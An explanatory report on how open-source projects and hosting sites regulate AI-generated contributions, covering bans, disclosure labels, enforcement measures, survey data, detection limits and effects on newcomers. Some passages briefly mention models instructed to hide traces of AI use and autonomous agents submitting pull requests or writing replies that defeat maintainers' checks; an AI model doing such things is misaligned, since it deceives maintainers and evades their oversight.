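In an earlier study, Hora and Robbes found that 78% of 118 policies permitted AI. The rise to 83.3% is weak evidence that projects are relaxing their rules, because the new sample includes less popular projects, 36 hand-picked ones and rules from instruction files for agents. Projects that write such files probably allow people to use agents.

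Yang and colleagues studied a smaller set of 67 projects to learn why maintainers with similar problems write such different rules. They began with the 800 most-starred projects, found 37 with explicit rules, and followed links from these to 30 more. They then sorted the projects by their main approach:

- Prohibitionist projects refuse generated contributions.
- Boundary-and-accountability projects allow them within limits and hold a person responsible.
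- Quality-first projects apply their existing standards to all code and write few rules specifically about AI.

The two researchers who did the sorting mostly agreed. They disagreed mainly about the last two groups, which can be hard to tell apart because a rule like "you must be able to explain your change" could be about AI or ordinary good practice. Because the researchers found many of the projects by following links from one policy to another, the study can't show how common each approach is.

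The policies are also new. Among the 10,000 most-starred projects, Hora and colleagues found 92 with a separate policy file, of which 84 dated from 2026. Maintainers had already revised about half of the 92. Of the 31 revisions with a clear explanation, eight tightened quality controls, seven changed the disclosure rules and three restricted AI use further.

### Projects that ban generated code

Gentoo, a version of Linux that volunteers maintain, has one of the oldest bans. Górny (2024) announced that its council had voted unanimously in April 2024 to forbid any content created with the assistance of AI language tools. The council may reconsider if someone makes a case for a tool without copyright, ethical or quality problems. zyxhere (2025) quoted the same wording on a public mailing list in August 2025. The word "assistance" is broad enough to cover a programmer who planned a change, understood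 every line and let a model finish two of them.

Servo, a browser engine, has a similarly broad rule, which Willison (2025) quotes as covering code, documentation, pull requests, issues and comments. Servo's ban was still in place on 12 October 2026, according to Open Source Says No, a website that catalogs AI bans. The site's checks that day also showed that the developers of the programming language Zig still refused patches and pull requests made with language models, and that QEMU's developers still declined anything they believed to contain generated content. Bonzini's proposal from May to allow some generated content had therefore not replaced QEMU's ban.

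The strictest entry in the catalog may be stb, a collection of small libraries for C and C++. Its maintainers don't accept AI-generated code or bug reports that an AI has reviewed or analyzed. This spares them long reports about trivial faults, but they also have to reject a report of a memory fault if a model helped find it, even when it includes a working reproducer that they could check in minutes.

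A policy can change within months. In August, when Hora and colleagues collected the rules of the search engine Meilisearch, contributors only had to disclose their use of AI. By 11 November, according to Open Source Says No, the project refused any generated content in external contributions, including tests and comments. The wording doesn't stop Meilisearch's own developers from using the tools. NetBox, a program for tracking network equipment, has relaxed its policy. Its developers replaced a ban on generated pull requests with guidance for agents.

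RedMonk observes that complete bans are most common among low-level system projects, where reviewers have the least time to spare. Gentoo, QEMU and Zig fit that description. A mistake in such software can affect every program that runs on it, which gives maintainers another reason to be careful.

### Permission and disclosure

webpack's *AI Usage Policy* is typical of the permissive kind. webpack, which packages JavaScript code for websites, lets contributors use any tool, but they must read and review all generated code and text before asking anyone else to. They count as the author, are fully accountable and should be able to answer questions during review. They should also be confident enough in the change to think that reviewing it is a good use of maintainers' time. LLVM's rules make the same main demands.

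Browser developers share a large set of tests called web-platform-tests. The project's *Policy for LLM (AI) Use* encourages contributors to explain in the commit message how they used a model, if it contributed significantly. In discussions, they must label any generated text and put it in a collapsed section, which lets maintainers read what the person wrote and skip the rest.

Projects that require disclosure of AI use differ on where it belongs and what it should include. Hora and colleagues found 68 policies that ask for it in the pull request's description and 28 that ask for it in the commit message. Some want a description of how the contributor used AI, while others want the name of the tool. Contributors to Kafka, which passes streams of data between programs, may use the "Co-authored-by" line that many agents add automatically. RustPython, a version of Python written in Rust, forbids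 that line and requires "Assisted-by" with the name of the agent and model. The developers of Requests, a Python library for web requests, tell people to remove every such line.

*Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) describes how two foundations label AI-generated code. In June 2023, the Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source projects, recommended but did not require a "Generated-by" label. OpenInfra, a foundation for cloud software, later required the label and added "Assisted-by" for cases where AI played a smaller part. It also has reviewers check the labels.

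Developers also need to know how much AI use triggers a rule. Actual Budget, a personal finance program, asks for disclosure if a model generated a "significant portion" of a submission. Godot comes closer to a usable threshold by presuming that a change of fewer than 15 lines is trivial. Kornia, an image-processing library, sorts submissions into three levels: human-written, AI-assisted and AI-generated. Its developers acknowledge that the last two can be hard to tell apart and promise not to punish anyone for choosing the wrong one.

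These labels describe how much the model wrote, but a reviewer may care more about how much the contributor understood. A programmer who has an agent write an entire function, then spends two hours testing and questioning it, would have to choose "AI-generated". Another who accepts a few suggested lines without thinking about them would choose "AI-assisted", although that patch may need more careful review. A more useful disclosure would describe what the contributor read, which tests they ran and what they are still unsure about.

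### When the hosting site makes the rules

Some projects are now subject to rules set by the sites that host them. In July 2026, members of Codeberg, a nonprofit site that hosts open-source projects, voted 358 to 144 to prohibit "vibe-coded projects". About half of the active members voted.

Codeberg's reasons include the cost of running the site, which is a concern even if the generated code is excellent. Some projects with one developer and almost no users were using at least as much storage and computing as its largest community projects. A type of disk drive that once cost Codeberg €700 had also risen to €3,700.

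In practice the rule is milder than a total ban. Codeberg expects it to have little effect on projects with an active community or a long history that predates language models, and will probably tolerate small experiments. The projects most likely to have to leave are those that agents create on their own, or that people write and maintain with heavy use of language models. Codeberg's moderators don't plan to delete projects en masse or scan for them automatically.

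Codeberg also says that people who send generated contributions to a project that forbids them may no longer be welcome on the site. This could make bans more effective at projects hosted there, such as Zig, because someone who ignores a ban risks losing access to Codeberg as well as having a patch rejected.

SourceHut, a smaller hosting service, followed with a stricter rule, set to take effect on 10 September. The new terms prohibit "original content written with or which facilitates the use of LLMs" and other generative AI. Because the ban covers only original content, users may still host copies of outside projects such as Linux, whose own developers accept generated code. Unlike stb's maintainers, SourceHut also lets programmers ask a model to review code or look for vulnerabilities, as long as the programmers then write what goes on the site themselves.

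SourceHut's staff will rely on people's honesty and won't use tools to detect AI. If they discover that someone lied, they will suspend the account. Existing projects can stay if they stop using AI, and those that want to keep using it have no fixed deadline for moving elsewhere. The staff said their reasons were mainly political and ethical, especially AI's energy use.

### How maintainers enforce the rules

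Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, examined the policies of 209 projects and recorded the penalties, which range from extra review or a warning to a permanent ban. Some policies mention no penalty. Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures against low-value generated contributions in their 281 policies:

| Measure | Times found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Close the pull request | 91 | Flink's developers close unrefined generated submissions without review |
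| Ban or block the user | 39 | OBS Studio may ban people for low-effort or incorrect ones |
| Refuse autonomous agents | 26 | Bitcoin's developers don't let agents open or run pull requests |
| Restrict new or outside contributors | 9 | Mypy's developers close newcomers' mostly generated pull requests |
| Require approval first | 6 | Docusaurus requires it for significant changes |
| Add instructions for agents | 4 | llama.cpp tells autonomous agents to stop and not return |
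| Label the pull request | 4 | Vitest's maintainers mark some "maybe automated" |
| Limit the number of pull requests | 3 | Kilo Code allows three at a time |
| Stop accepting outside pull requests | 3 | PocketBase accepts them only from existing collaborators |
| Name offenders publicly | 3 | Ghostty keeps a public list of people it has blocked |

Closing a pull request unread is the quickest option, and a written rule makes it easier to do without an argument. As a small safeguard, Vitest's maintainers close a pull request marked "maybe automated" after three days unless a real person responds. A genuine contributor only has to send one message, and the rule clears out submissions whose senders have lost interest. An agent could also write the message, so the rule works best against people who never return to their pull requests.

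The instructions for agents work only if the agent reads and follows them, and the person running it can tell it to ignore the project's rules. A ban on that person's account doesn't depend on the agent following instructions, although the person may be able to open another account.

A limit on open pull requests stops one person from flooding a project, but it does little when many people each send one or two. At the Transformers library, the people whose pull requests maintainers had labelled as slop sent an average of 1.5 each, so a limit of three would probably have stopped few of them. PocketBase's complete closure of pull requests does work when many people submit, but it rejects everyone's code. Its maintainers call the closure temporary and suggest that people open an issue with a link to their own copy of the project. The maintainers can then look at a good fix when they have time,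 much as Saffron proposed for prototypes.

Ghostty's developers can put a person on a public list that blocks them from all future contributions, and they invite other projects to use the list. Sharing it could save a lot of repeated work. But if one project wrongly lists a newcomer, several others could block them before looking at their code.

### Which measures people would adopt

Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers about how they were coping and drew up a list of 11 measures. They then asked 229 people involved in open source how likely they were to adopt each one in their own projects. The researchers used the interviews to estimate the effort involved.

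| Measure | Likely or very likely to adopt | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten automatic tests and checks | 73% | Low |
| Close submissions with obvious warning signs unread | 71% | Low |
| Make contributors show that they understand the change | 67% | Medium |
| Require disclosure of AI use | 63% | Low |
| Ask about plans or permission before review | 62% | Medium |
| Fit the AI policy to the project's mission | 60% | Medium |
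| Flag risky submissions, for example by account age or size | 58% | Medium |
| Use AI reviewers as a first filter | 48% | High |
| Judge the contributor's intent before the code | 43% | High |
| Require a verified identity or a trusted member's endorsement | 39% | High |
| Share the sorting of submissions among more people | 34% | High |

These figures show how willing respondents were to use each measure, not whether it works. People may prefer what is easy. More than half of the respondents supported every measure that takes low or medium effort, and every high-effort measure had less support. Projects that are short of reviewers can hardly ask more people to help sort submissions, even if that would be the best solution.

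Opinions on AI reviewers were divided, with 48% of respondents likely to adopt them, 39% unlikely and 13% neutral. One maintainer said that models are "very poor at detecting other LLMs". That complaint matters less if a project uses the tool to check whether a patch works, which doesn't require knowing who wrote it.

Support for endorsement by a trusted member was low, perhaps because of the work it would create. In the family-tree project, one of the two volunteers would have to get to know each newcomer before the newcomer could submit a fix, which would shift their work from reviewing patches to judging people. Endorsement might be more practical in a large project with hundreds of trusted members, as long as they didn't endorse everyone who asked.

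Many respondents wanted evidence that contributors understand their changes. Afroz and colleagues suggest asking why a change is needed, what alternatives the contributor tried and why those failed. They believe this understanding is harder to fake than a patch. But a contributor can paste the questions into a model, which may well give good answers about the project and the code. Answers are more revealing when they concern something only the contributor can know, such as how they found the bug or what happened when they ran the fix on their own data.

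Maintainers can check evidence of testing more easily than they can check a contributor's understanding. They can confirm that a test fails on the old code and passes on the new without judging the contributor. In the policy revisions that Hora and colleagues read, one project's maintainers explained that they now "require proof that AI-assisted PRs actually work". Another project's commit message was "gate contributions on evidence, not permission".

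### Whether policies change what people do

*Making AI Visible, Not Vanished* (Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. According to Hora and colleagues, it analyzes 385 AI policies and links their adoption to more disclosure, richer discussion during review and greater involvement by maintainers. Rahman and colleagues describe these results as associations. They also mention "differences in code-quality outcomes", but don't say whether quality rose or fell.

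A policy can be associated with more thorough reviews or more disclosure without causing either. Projects choose when to write a policy, and they may do so just after a bad month or when a new maintainer takes charge of reviews. Reviews could then become more thorough even if nobody read the policy. Contributors might also disclose more because agents had started adding labels by default. Comparing each project with similar ones that had no policy would help but couldn't rule out every other cause.

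If reviewers and contributors exchange more useful comments, the code may improve and a newcomer may learn something, but the discussion also takes up maintainers' time. A policy that raised the average review from one hour to an hour and a half, without raising the share of good submissions, would increase the hours spent per merged change. To show whether policies reduce the review burden, studies would need to measure maintainers' time, including the time spent on refused pull requests.

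The increase in disclosure is easier to believe, because honest people may not have known they should disclose until they read the rule. Disclosure is otherwise patchy. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) examined 14,300 commits and found explicit disclosure in 29.5%. It describes attribution as strategic communication, in which developers consider how others will react. Contributors disclosed AI use from the start in only about 14% of the pull requests that maintainers had labelled as slop.

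*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most of the repositories it studied had no guidelines for coding agents. More than 67.5% of AI-co-authored pull requests came from people who had not previously written any of the project's code. Maintainers merged AI-co-authored pull requests faster and with minimal feedback. Much generated code is therefore entering projects without being subject to the conditions that a typical policy imposes.

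### Rules that nobody can check

Maintainers can't reliably tell whether a model wrote a piece of code. On Godot's forum, a participant in *Changes to Godot Contribution Policies* pointed out that automatic AI detectors are very inaccurate and may flag code because it is clean and well organized. Another replied that detection was irrelevant, since Godot's developers want to train future maintainers. That may be a good reason for a ban, but enforcing one would still require someone to identify model-written code.

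Suspicion is a poor basis for enforcing a ban on generated code. Suppose the family-tree project has such a ban and receives 100 pull requests. Its maintainers suspect 70% of the generated ones, but also 10% of those that people wrote themselves.

| Generated pull requests | Rightly suspected | Wrongly suspected | Share of suspicions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 out of 100 | 28 | 6 | 18% |
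| 10 out of 100 | 7 | 9 | 56% |

When more people obey the ban, a larger share of those the maintainers suspect have done nothing wrong. If the number of generated pull requests drops from 40 to 10, more than half of all suspicions are mistaken, even though the maintainers are as good at spotting generated code as before.

Codeberg reports that people who put real effort into analyzing a bug have been accused of using a model, while others instruct their models to hide the usual traces. The developers of Deno, which runs JavaScript programs, promise not to penalize AI use but reject pull requests if they suspect it was not disclosed. This policy is fair to contributors who disclose their AI use, but it doesn't protect people who write code by hand that looks generated.

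Honest contributors can also lose out under a disclosure rule. Suppose a patch has a 60% chance of being merged, but only 45% if the contributor discloses that a model helped. If maintainers detect one in ten cases of hidden use and reject those patches, a contributor who hides it still has a 54% chance. Hiding stops being worthwhile only if maintainers catch more than a quarter of cases, impose a heavier penalty or treat disclosed code more favorably. Only more favorable treatment works if maintainers detect nothing.

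A ban gives contributors a stronger incentive to hide their use of a language model, because those who disclose it have no chance of acceptance. De Icaza was honest with Godot's developers, and they rejected his fix. Someone less honest might well have had the same code accepted. A ban therefore tends to keep out the people who respect it, while its effect on everyone else depends on maintainers guessing whether a model wrote the code.

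Requirements that apply to all code avoid much of this trouble, because a maintainer can enforce them without first deciding whether AI was involved. The maintainer can check whether a pull request is small, whether its new test fails on the old code and whether the author answers a question sensibly. Disclosing AI use can still help the reviewer decide where to look, and it works better for that than as grounds for punishment.

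### What happens to newcomers

Many measures screen contributors by their history, which is easy to check. An automatic filter can reject accounts less than a year old or hold back anyone without an earlier merged change. It will stop many people who have just discovered coding agents, but it will also stop a student making an honest first attempt, and it won't stop a patient attacker. One Reddit user quoted by Afroz and colleagues warned that some people build realistic GitHub profiles to sneak harmful code into projects later.

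In the short run, a project loses little by keeping out strangers. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Pinto and colleagues in which casual contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote only 1.7% of the commits. A tired maintainer must find it very attractive to deal with half as many people and lose so few commits.

The loss comes later, because nearly all long-term contributors start with a first patch. In another study cited by Rahman and colleagues, Steinmacher and colleagues found that about 30% of people whose pull requests were not accepted said the experience had demotivated them or discouraged further contributions. The study predates projects' AI policies. A newcomer whose handwritten patch is closed without comment as suspected slop has even less reason to try again.

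A project that shuts out newcomers may look stable for years, because its existing maintainers are still there and have more time. The lack of trained replacements becomes clear only when those maintainers leave. Afroz and colleagues call this a "rigidity trap". They haven't followed projects long enough to show that it happens, but the mechanism is plausible, and a survey taken a few months after a project closes to newcomers wouldn't detect it.

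They compare the problem to protecting a website from an attack, where unplugging the server would block legitimate traffic too. They would rather have projects ask for a small sign of engagement that is easy for a genuine newcomer to give but tedious for someone sending dozens of patches. They also want hosting platforms to help, because contribution charts and pull request counts reward activity across the whole site, while maintainers have to handle the resulting pull requests one at a time.

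For the family-tree project, a workable rule might let a newcomer submit one small fix, however new their account, with a test and a sentence about how they ran into the problem. They could then have to wait for a maintainer to answer before submitting another. This would hold back someone who wanted to send twenty patches in an afternoon, but would hardly affect a user who had just found one bug, such as the program rejecting her birthday.
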